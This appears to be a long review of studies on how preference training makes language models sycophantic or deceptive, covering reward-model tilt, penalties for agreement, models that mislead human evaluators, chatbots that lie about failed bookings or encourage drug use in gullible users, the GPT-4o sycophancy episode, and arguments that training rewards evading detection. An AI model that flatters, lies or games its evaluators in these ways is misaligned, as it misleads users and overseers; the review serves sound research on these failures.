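Shapira and colleagues looked for tilt using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test set. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but says they aren't sure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" A model answered each prompt 64 times when told to support the user's position and 64 times when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

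On most prompts, corrections received a higher average reward than agreeing answers, but on roughly 30–40% the agreeing answers scored higher. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Some of the measured tilt may reflect a preference for style or correctness rather than agreement. The two sets of instructions probably produced different styles as well as different positions, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. Their list of prompts also includes a template in which the user suggests the correct answer. If they counted those prompts in the total, some of the tilt would be a preference for the truth.

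To test whether tilt predicts behaviour, they split the prompts into those with positive and negative tilt. They applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained on example answers but not on preferences. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with positive tilt and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

This test is fairly weak. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so a match was likely as long as the tilt carried over from one model's answers to another's. The test also checks only the direction of change for two large groups, not how accurately tilt predicts the size of the change on a single prompt. The Llama model was more sycophantic with PPO training than without it, but that is only one pair of models. OpenAI said its April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic because training had given too much weight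 to short-term feedback, which also fits the theory.

In an earlier experiment, whether optimisation increased sycophancy depended on the reward model. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had the model OpenChat-3.5 comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Selecting the best of up to 32 comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely when the reward model UltraRM scored them, and less closely when Starling-RM did. Yet a model that other researchers had trained from OpenChat-3.5 by reinforcement learning against Starling-RM was more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5 itself. The difference was small and came from 100 poems, so it could be noise, but best-of-N results may not always predict what training will do.

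### Sycophancy from other sources

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three models with published intermediate versions. Across three tests of each model, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score after the preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

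These results are compatible with the theory, under which preference training can lower sycophancy when the tilt is negative. But they are evidence against the idea that most sycophancy comes from preference training, at least in these models, which have no more than eight billion parameters. Yang and colleagues point out that other models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers.

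*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Shapira and colleagues' account of where tilt comes from. The researchers took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that OLMo 3 answered correctly and challenged its answers in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet the DPO data didn't favour agreement. About 6% of both the chosen and the rejected answers agreed with a position the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

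Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO trains a policy towards whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, so OLMo 3 apparently learned the larger model's tendency to give in along with its other qualities. When the researchers trained only on these pairs, OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, it gave in 0.6% of the time.

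The covariance result could still hold here, because the reward implied by DPO might favour giving in on questions unlike those in the data. The step from choices to reward is the weak point, because Theorem 4 assumes unlimited comparisons for every prompt. A real reward model has to generalise from other prompts, and can acquire a bias that wasn't in anyone's choices. In this case humans didn't make the choices, since the developers assigned the labels by model size or had GPT-4.1 judge the answers.

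The size of the increase also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues challenged the same model's answers to maths and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with arguments and citations. The rate at which the model gave in rose by only 3.3 percentage points during DPO, but it was already 60.5% beforehand.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic than the base policy. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Developers can get it by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

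> λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀))

In the blender example, λ is 0.405, which cancels the whole tilt, so the policy still agrees 20% of the time at any β. In the example with rare persuasive lies, λ is zero at β = 1 and β = 2, where agreement falls anyway. λ rises to 0.47 at β = 3 and 1.08 at β = 5.

The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to a prompt, so it controls how often the policy agrees but not which agreeing answers it gives. In the second example, at β = 3, the penalty keeps agreement at 20%, but the persuasive lies rise from 1% of agreeing answers in the base policy to 99%.

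To apply the penalty, developers need to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers agree with it. Calculating λ for a single prompt also requires sampling and scoring many answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest using one value for all prompts with a false belief, chosen so that agreement doesn't rise on average. Agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

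If developers mistake a user's true belief for a false one, the penalty applies to a truthful answer. Papadatos and Freedman faced this problem when they built a classifier that detects sycophancy from a reward model's activations. When they trained it only on questions of opinion, it learned to treat any agreement as sycophantic. They added examples in which the user could be right or wrong about whether a film review was positive, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

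Subtracting the classifier's score from UltraRM's reward reversed the earlier result, so that selecting from more comments made the feedback less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite this as evidence for their approach. It shows that a penalty can reduce sycophancy, but Papadatos and Freedman set the penalty's size by a different rule, and comments on poems have no right answer. Nobody has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

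Even a perfect version would only prevent sycophancy from increasing. It would leave in place the base policy's sycophancy, which was most of the total in the models that Yang and colleagues studied. It also wouldn't affect lies that evaluators miss for other reasons, such as a false claim about a product when the customer has no opinion.

The detector that decides whether an answer agrees will also make mistakes. Answers often imply a position or convey it through what they leave out, so a neutral answer is hard to tell from a mild endorsement. Endorsements that the detector misses keep their full reward, and as β rises, the policy will produce more of the kinds that the detector tends to miss.

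## Experiments in which trained models misled their evaluators

If training favours whatever evaluators fail to catch, it should make models harder to judge. To test this, researchers need questions with known correct answers, so they can compare those with the answers evaluators approved.

The results also depend on who the evaluators are. Paid evaluators usually judge answers to other people's questions, and the model has no information about the evaluators. Ordinary users judge answers to their own messages, which often reveal what they want to hear. Some experiments use language models in place of paid evaluators or users. These experiments can show what a model learns from a given kind of feedback, but not how often people give that feedback.

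### Persuasive answers to reading and coding questions

Wen and colleagues tested real evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. Earlier readers with no time limit had determined the right answer, and the other option was the wrong answer with the most votes. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

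Each of the three set-ups had its own source of reward. One reward model for the reading task learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and another learned from 38,716 choices by ordinary users voting on Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed its two easiest tests. This rule matched evaluators' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as closely as evaluators matched one another (0.63).

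The researchers trained models with seven billion parameters using PPO. Evaluators judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

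| Source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, so the extra approval didn't reflect better answers.

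In the reading task, the model chose the right answer about half the time, so J is about one minus twice the share of wrong verdicts. In the first row of the table, J therefore fell from about 0.14 to about −0.17, meaning evaluators became more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one. Using their verdicts as rewards in another round of training would have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

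Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people either.

The evaluators' written reasons suggest that they were misled by the trained model's more consistent arguments and more convincing invented quotations and statistics. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests than on reading the code. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote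 but only 27% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

It's unclear how many of the wrong answers were lies. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a classifier applied to a model's activations, and it did little better than chance on their model. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' model may just have been making errors and defending them more skilfully, but the failure of one kind of probe is weak evidence for that.

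To check whether the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained models with an accurate reward, given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. They had people judge these models' outputs on 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers increased much less than under the flawed rewards.

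This is good evidence that PPO doesn't make models misleading under every reward. In the reading task, though, the accurate reward ignored the argument, so the model gained nothing by making it more persuasive. Evaluators found these arguments unconvincing and often said they weren't sure. The comparison doesn't test a reward that is accurate but also depends partly on how convincing the argument is.

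### What was missing from the reading task

Three other researchers, who had planned to build on this work, re-ran the reading experiment and found that each of their trained models gave the same answer about 98% of the time, either "A" or "B" depending on the model. The checkpoint they started training from already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases.

The researchers looked for a reason and found that the code kept only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story. The average story has about 5,000 tokens, so the model usually received less than a tenth of the text. The researchers then had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories. In 88.6% of training examples, it rated the shortened story as having too little information to answer the question.

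The reward models had even less information than the policy, because they never saw the story. Given a question, two options and an argument, they could favour arguments that sounded right but couldn't check them. Since the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, the most reliable way to gain reward was to argue more persuasively. Wen and colleagues had presented their method as a standard pipeline. Their table of training data lists the reward models' inputs without a story, but they don't discuss the omission in the text or mention that the policy's stories were cut.

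The critics fixed one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as reward increased. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

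The missing text doesn't explain everything, however. When the critics used the shortened stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The new model or the new instructions must have made some difference, unless this was variation between runs. This doesn't fit well with the critics' own summary, in which they attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information.

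Higher accuracy also doesn't rule out more persuasive falsehoods. The repaired model still got 28% of answers wrong, and training could have made those answers more convincing. Testing this would require human evaluators, and the critics didn't repeat the human study.

The researchers didn't retrain the programming model either. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But they doubted that this explained most of the programming result.

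In a published reply, the original team said that the flawed supervision was part of the design. They argued that real evaluators can't check a long text in a few minutes, and that earlier experiments had also withheld the text from evaluators. They added that common training software often shortens inputs, and that they had never instructed, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. The critics had already pointed out that evaluators in one of those earlier experiments had help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

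The critique doesn't undermine the measurements of human judgement. The evaluators had the full story, and in all three set-ups they approved many more wrong answers after the models were trained. Wen and colleagues showed that a model trained against a reward computed without access to the truth may learn arguments that also persuade people who could check the answer but have little time. This fits the theory that training optimises what the evaluator can observe.

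The experiments didn't show that preference training usually has this effect, or how large the effect would be under better conditions. In the reading task, human choices shaped the rewards, but the rewards did not take the text into account. The programming result has fewer known problems, but its training reward was a rule that imitated evaluators and involved no human feedback. A flawed reward caused the effect in both tasks, and it's only a presumption that ordinary human feedback would be flawed enough to do the same.

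### Training on users' ratings

The critics accept that a model can gain by misleading the people who rate it. They point out that where this has happened in deployed products, the feedback came from users, not paid evaluators. One of the critics had already co-led a study of user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained chat models on ratings from simulated users.

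The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which resembles DPO but learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings before starting the next round. The main model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also played most of the users. There were four kinds of conversation.

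| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | Not admitting that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user doing it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks |
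| Political questions | Strong agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The booking task has the clearest ground truth. The assistant tries to book and gets an error message that the user can't see. The user tends to rate it badly if it mentions the error. After training, the assistant often lied to the user that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it asked for more details as though it hadn't yet tried to book, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea.

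The original model had behaved well in nearly all of these situations, though it sometimes gave harmful advice. Problem behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned to behave this way. The feedback almost certainly caused the change, since the researchers chose it and could compare each model with the version before training. But nobody knows how many real users would give such feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice task is unrealistic, because it assumes that a user who does the harmful thing will enjoy it and then rate the assistant more highly.

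### Finding the susceptible users

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy task into susceptible users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others, who preferred appropriate advice. Each user also had a short description, and those of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

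The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of users, and it continued to give the others appropriate advice. It didn't need an explicit hint that a user was gullible, since it also learned to target users based on other differences in their descriptions.

Suppose a good rating is worth 1 and a bad one −1. Giving everyone appropriate advice earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, because only the 2% of users who are susceptible rate it badly. Encouraging everyone earns −0.96. A policy that can identify the susceptible users and encourage only them earns 1. A developer watching the average reward would see it rise by only 0.04, but for each susceptible user the reward rises from −1 to 1. The evaluator with five false beliefs created the same problem, because their feedback also looked excellent on average.

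Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't clearly detect the change, even when every user was susceptible. When only 2% were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues suggest that developers need to inspect answers to the kinds of prompts used in training.

They tried two remedies. One, mixing in public datasets of safe and unsafe answers, did little to prevent harmful encouragement, even when those datasets made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which therefore overstated how much safer the model had become.

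The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini reject conversations that looked harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filtered model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking. The filter caught the false claims but often missed this subtler deception, which continued to earn reward. The same thing could happen with any detector that recognises false statements better than evasive ones.

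Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, which it hadn't done during training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often considered manipulating or deceiving the user for the user's own good. This written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answers, but it suggests that a monitor looking only for malicious intentions would miss much of the behaviour.

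This kind of targeting is harder with paid evaluators, because the model usually has no information about them. But when they chat with the model themselves and then rate its answers, their messages can reveal what they would like to hear.

### Claims that stop following the facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a situation much like the blender example. An assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of features. The customer asks about one feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers varied whether the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this out.

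The researchers created 3,600 scenarios and used another language model to classify the assistant's claims. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, before and after preference training.

| The assistant's list | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
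| Doesn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The claims in the bottom row are lies. In the middle row, the assistant claims to know something it doesn't. The three cases were equally common in the test, so before training the list supported 73% of Llama-3-8B's claims that the product had the feature. After training, it supported only 39%. A customer would have had much less reason to believe the trained assistant, although it sounded more helpful.

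No real customers or paid evaluators took part in training these models. They came from *RLHS*, where Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and chose which of two conversations it preferred. With ordinary preference training, the simulated customer made this choice straight after the conversation, before finding out whether the product had the feature. A false claim was therefore nearly impossible to catch. (Waiting until the customer knows the outcome is one proposed remedy.)

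*RLHS* also measured customers' outcomes. Buying a suitable product at the lowest available price scored 1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. During Llama-2-7B's training, customers' satisfaction rose while their average score fell below 0, the score for buying nothing.

Liang and colleagues argue that the models became indifferent to the truth, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit". To measure this, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about the facts and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, p. They then compared p with its claim to the customer, y, which is 1 if the assistant asserted the fact and 0 if it denied it:

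> Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 if the model's claims closely follow its beliefs or consistently contradict them, and near 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the facts but not much more confused about them. Bottman and Oblomkov found much the same in their collapsed models.

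However, the index can't show that a model is indifferent to the truth. An assistant that knows which products lack a feature but almost always says they have it would also score near 1, though it might be consistently lying whenever the truth would disappoint the customer. The multiple-choice question also measures belief only indirectly, since the model may process the same facts differently in a conversation than when answering a test question.

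After training, the models made false claims slightly more readily when the list didn't address them than when it contradicted them. Llama-3-8B's odds of claiming a feature rose about 21-fold when the list didn't specify whether the product had it, and 16-fold when the list showed that the product lacked it.

Liang and colleagues also looked for paltering, misleading people with literally true statements, like the answer that mentioned only the blender's powerful motor. They estimated that paltering lowered the customer's score by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, on the same scale from −1 to 1. It had become more harmful than making claims without evidence.

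The estimates for paltering are less reliable than the figures in the table. The model o3-mini labeled answers for paltering and other misleading habits, and people who did the same task agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Its labels matched the majority of people 70% to 90% of the time, but a majority means less when people disagree so much. The effect of training also depended on the setting. Liang and colleagues report that paltering increased by 57.8% in the shopping test and by 7.9% in a test with 100 different assistant roles.

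### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case involving real users. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

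OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It later gave a more specific account. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably increased the sycophancy.

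This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI presents it as an early assessment and doesn't demonstrate it. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. To isolate the effect of users' ratings, OpenAI would need to train the same update with and without the ratings and compare the results, which it doesn't report doing. Williams and colleagues could attribute their models' behaviour to ratings because they controlled them, but unlike OpenAI, they had no real users.

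The account has stronger evidence about how the problem escaped notice. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went ahead with the release because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

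Users' approval was therefore part of the reward during training and then part of the evidence that training had improved the model. The trial with users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to earn good ratings could be expected to do well in it. The same problem would arise if a developer trained a model on paid evaluators' choices and then asked similar evaluators whether it had improved. Wen and colleagues avoided this by comparing approval with answers they already knew to be right.

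The episode shows less about lying, because OpenAI's account doesn't establish how often GPT-4o contradicted what it represented as true, as it may have done when praising a poor idea. The account also doesn't identify who or what supplied the main reward signal, so it can't show whether paid evaluators would have given better feedback than users did. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even if users in a trial like the model.

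## Whether the model learns honesty or learns what evaluators believe

A model that tells the truth and a model that says whatever its evaluators will accept give the same answers wherever the evaluators are right, so approval ratings can't distinguish them there. Their answers differ only where the evaluators are wrong, which includes many questions nobody can check. A developer who sees honest answers throughout training therefore still has to determine whether the model learned to tell the truth or to say what evaluators accept.

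### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates the machinery to protect a diamond. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them. But some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look the same as if the diamond were safe.

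The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera shows afterwards. So the developers attach a second output to the same network, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on cases that people can judge, such as those where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering would be obvious.

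Two different reporters would get every one of those cases right. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into terms people use. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The human simulator ignores most of that picture and reports what a person who saw the video and the plan would conclude. In the shop, a translator would answer from the blender's test record, while a simulator would answer as someone who had never seen it.

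The two reporters give identical answers in training, so the feedback rewards them equally. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for plausible cases in which a method fails, and treat even one as a reason to keep looking for a better method. They don't claim that training would produce the simulator.

The simulator and the translator fit correctly labelled data equally well, but if an evaluator mislabels a case, the simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano, Cotra and Xu leave labelling errors out of their main argument because an equal fit was already enough to worry them, although such errors are normal in preference training.

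A rough calculation shows how little error it takes. Suppose each rule gives 95% probability to the answer it favours. On a mislabelled question, the simulator gave the recorded label 95% and the translator gave it 5%. The label is 19 times as likely under the simulator, an advantage of log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits. If 2% of 20,000 labels contain a predictable mistake, the advantage comes to about 1,700 bits. Under a learning rule that preferred the shortest total description of the data, the simulator would win unless it took 1,700 more bits to specify than the translator. That is about 212 characters of text, and a language model has already learned a great deal about what people believe. (Real training doesn't count bits like this, so the figure only gives a sense of scale.)

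Random errors in the labels don't help the simulator, because it can't predict them any better than the translator can. Both rules therefore incur the same loss on those labels.

Finding a training method that reliably prefers the translator has proved hard. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, on the grounds that a simulator ignores most of that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would then vary with the state without being any more accurate.

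Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest training several reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. If a reporter does well in training and then fails on harder cases, it has most likely been copying human judgement, so a report that no person would have made is worth attention even if the other reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if developers train the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for variety.

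### Whether honesty earns the most reward

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) goes further and argues that training would select against consistent honesty in a very capable model. In its scenario, a company trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks and takes only the most obvious safety measures. Alex can do scientific research without help, so it understands how its own training works and what its evaluators tend to believe.

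Such a model could always be honest, or it could be honest except when it can tell that the evaluators would prefer a different answer. Cotra calls the second policy playing the training game. The two policies earn the same reward on most questions, and the second earns more on the rest. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding or softening the discovery.

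Obvious fixes change which answers are rewarded but don't remove the incentive to deceive. More thoughtful evaluators would catch more falsehoods, but Alex, the model in Cotra's scenario, would then benefit from learning which ones they still miss. According to Cotra, honesty can at best do as well as playing the training game, and only if Alex is never in a training situation where it could realise that dishonesty would get more reward.

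Training doesn't always find the policy that would earn the most reward. Honesty might be a simpler rule, and training might settle on it even if it earns less reward. Cotra doesn't find this persuasive, because it relies on training being suboptimal in exactly the way we would like. Experiments so far have had mixed results. Zhang's coding models showed no sign of learning a general way to fool their tests in 400 steps, whereas Williams and colleagues' chat models learned to target the 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement. The difference may be that the chat models could tell from a user's description when dishonesty would be rewarded.

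One reply to Cotra is that developers could design rewards that bring honesty closer to the best policy. Suppose an evaluator answers 400 yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and is well calibrated, so that 320 of the answers are true. If the model gets a point each time it agrees with the evaluator, constant agreement earns 400 points and honesty earns 320. But the evaluator's own confidence implies that only about 320 of their answers are true, with a standard deviation of 8. A developer could therefore penalise any set of answers that agrees with the evaluator more than 344 times, which is three standard deviations above 320. An honest model would rarely exceed that limit, and the most a dishonest model could gain over it falls from 80 points to 24. As a share of the total, that advantage falls from 6% with 400 questions to 1.2% with 10,000.

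No test of this sort can make honesty the only winning policy, though. A model could again use the random-number trick, disagreeing with the evaluator on a random fifth of the questions. It would pass as often as an honest model, but only 68% of its answers would be true.

The more serious difficulty is that real evaluators aren't well calibrated. If an evaluator is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time, an honest model agrees with them on about 240 of the 400 questions. A test with a target of about 320 agreements would then penalise honesty. Developers could train only on questions that evaluators are almost certain about, but then the model would get no feedback on anything people find uncertain.

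Cotra has accepted that better rewards, debate between AI systems and consistency checks would shrink the gap, and says the argument was about training without such efforts. Cotra still expects some gap to remain, but thinks other advances, such as better ways to examine a model's internal workings, might make training favour honesty overall. On that reading, the two sides disagree about how large the remaining gap would be and whether training would lead the model to exploit it, and neither has measured the gap.

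### What punishing caught lies teaches

Developers can penalise only the lies they notice, so each penalty is consistent with two lessons, "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying". If other lies go unnoticed and earn reward, only the second lesson fits all the rewards and penalties the model received. According to a 2025 argument, training of this kind will eventually produce models that break rules whenever they can get away with it.

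On this view, setting traps for the model doesn't change its goals. It learns which deceptions get caught, much as a prisoner caught escaping learns which routes the guards watch but would still leave if the guards disappeared. A general preference for simple rules doesn't help much either, because game-playing systems already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

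The argument is mainly about future systems that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning, and about behaviour far worse than lying. It includes the caveat that present-day RLHF is different, because the model gets most of its abilities beforehand, from predicting text, and developers limit how far the feedback can change it.

Learning honesty and learning what evaluators believe lead to different behaviour only if the model can predict which lies will be caught. If evaluators catch most lies and miss the rest at random, a model that learns to avoid detection learns not to lie. If they miss lies only on topics the model can recognise, it earns more reward by lying on those topics, as with the evaluator who held five false beliefs.

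This supports one reply to the argument, which is that monitors only have to be good enough that the model in training can't systematically exploit them. That standard is still demanding, but it is much easier to meet than catching every lie.

Another reply is that developers usually reward what a model does over a short period, so training won't reinforce a long deception whose benefits come later. Models might then learn to avoid detection, but that wouldn't be inevitable. This reply works better for elaborate schemes than for ordinary lies, because a lie in a single answer gets its reward immediately.

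The argument also seems too broad. It is directed at rewards based only on what a model visibly does, and its proponent hopes that rewards based partly on the model's internal state might do better. But those rewards would sometimes be wrong too, and a model could learn to imitate the internal signs of sincerity. The proponent has partly conceded this. If every imperfect reward teaches a model to avoid detection, the argument gives developers no way to choose between rewards, and they still have to compare how many lies each one misses and how predictable those lies are.

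### When strong models copy weak labels

Experiments can test which rule a model picks up if the researchers know the truth and the model's teacher doesn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the fallible evaluator. They trained the small model on a task with correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, and measured

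> performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only somewhat weaker, and almost none with the weakest teachers. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred, they usually recovered only about 10%. This task is the closest to preference training, and even a perfect result would only have meant matching people's choices, including any mistakes.

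Larger student models copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to human teachers. A large model may not already have a way to represent a small model's peculiar errors, but it has learned what people tend to think from huge amounts of text.

They therefore tried labels with other kinds of errors. For the first three tests in the table, they used simple classifiers that read the internal activations of a language model answering science questions. For the last, they went back to training whole models and added the teacher's verdict to each prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?"

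| Errors in the labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| Mistakes of a simpler classifier, which the student could reproduce exactly | Little more than its teacher knew |
| Random, with the same overall error rate | Much better answers than the labels it was trained on |
| Mistakes of the simpler classifier, plus random ones | About as much as the simpler classifier knew |
| The teacher's verdict stated in the prompt | 0.2% of the gap recovered, compared with about 20% without the added sentence |

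The third row shows the difference between the two kinds of error most clearly. The student learned what its teacher believed, including the systematic errors, but not the teacher's random mistakes.

The last row resembles a conversation in which the user states an opinion, but it is an extreme case. The stated verdict always matched the training label, whereas real users don't always give an opinion and evaluators don't always agree with them. Still, it shows how completely a model's answers can stop reflecting its knowledge when the evaluator's belief is easy to infer.

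Burns and colleagues made students rely more on their own knowledge by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps if the student already leans towards the truth. When the prompt stated the teacher's verdict, the method recovered only about 5% of the gap on average, with a wide margin of error.

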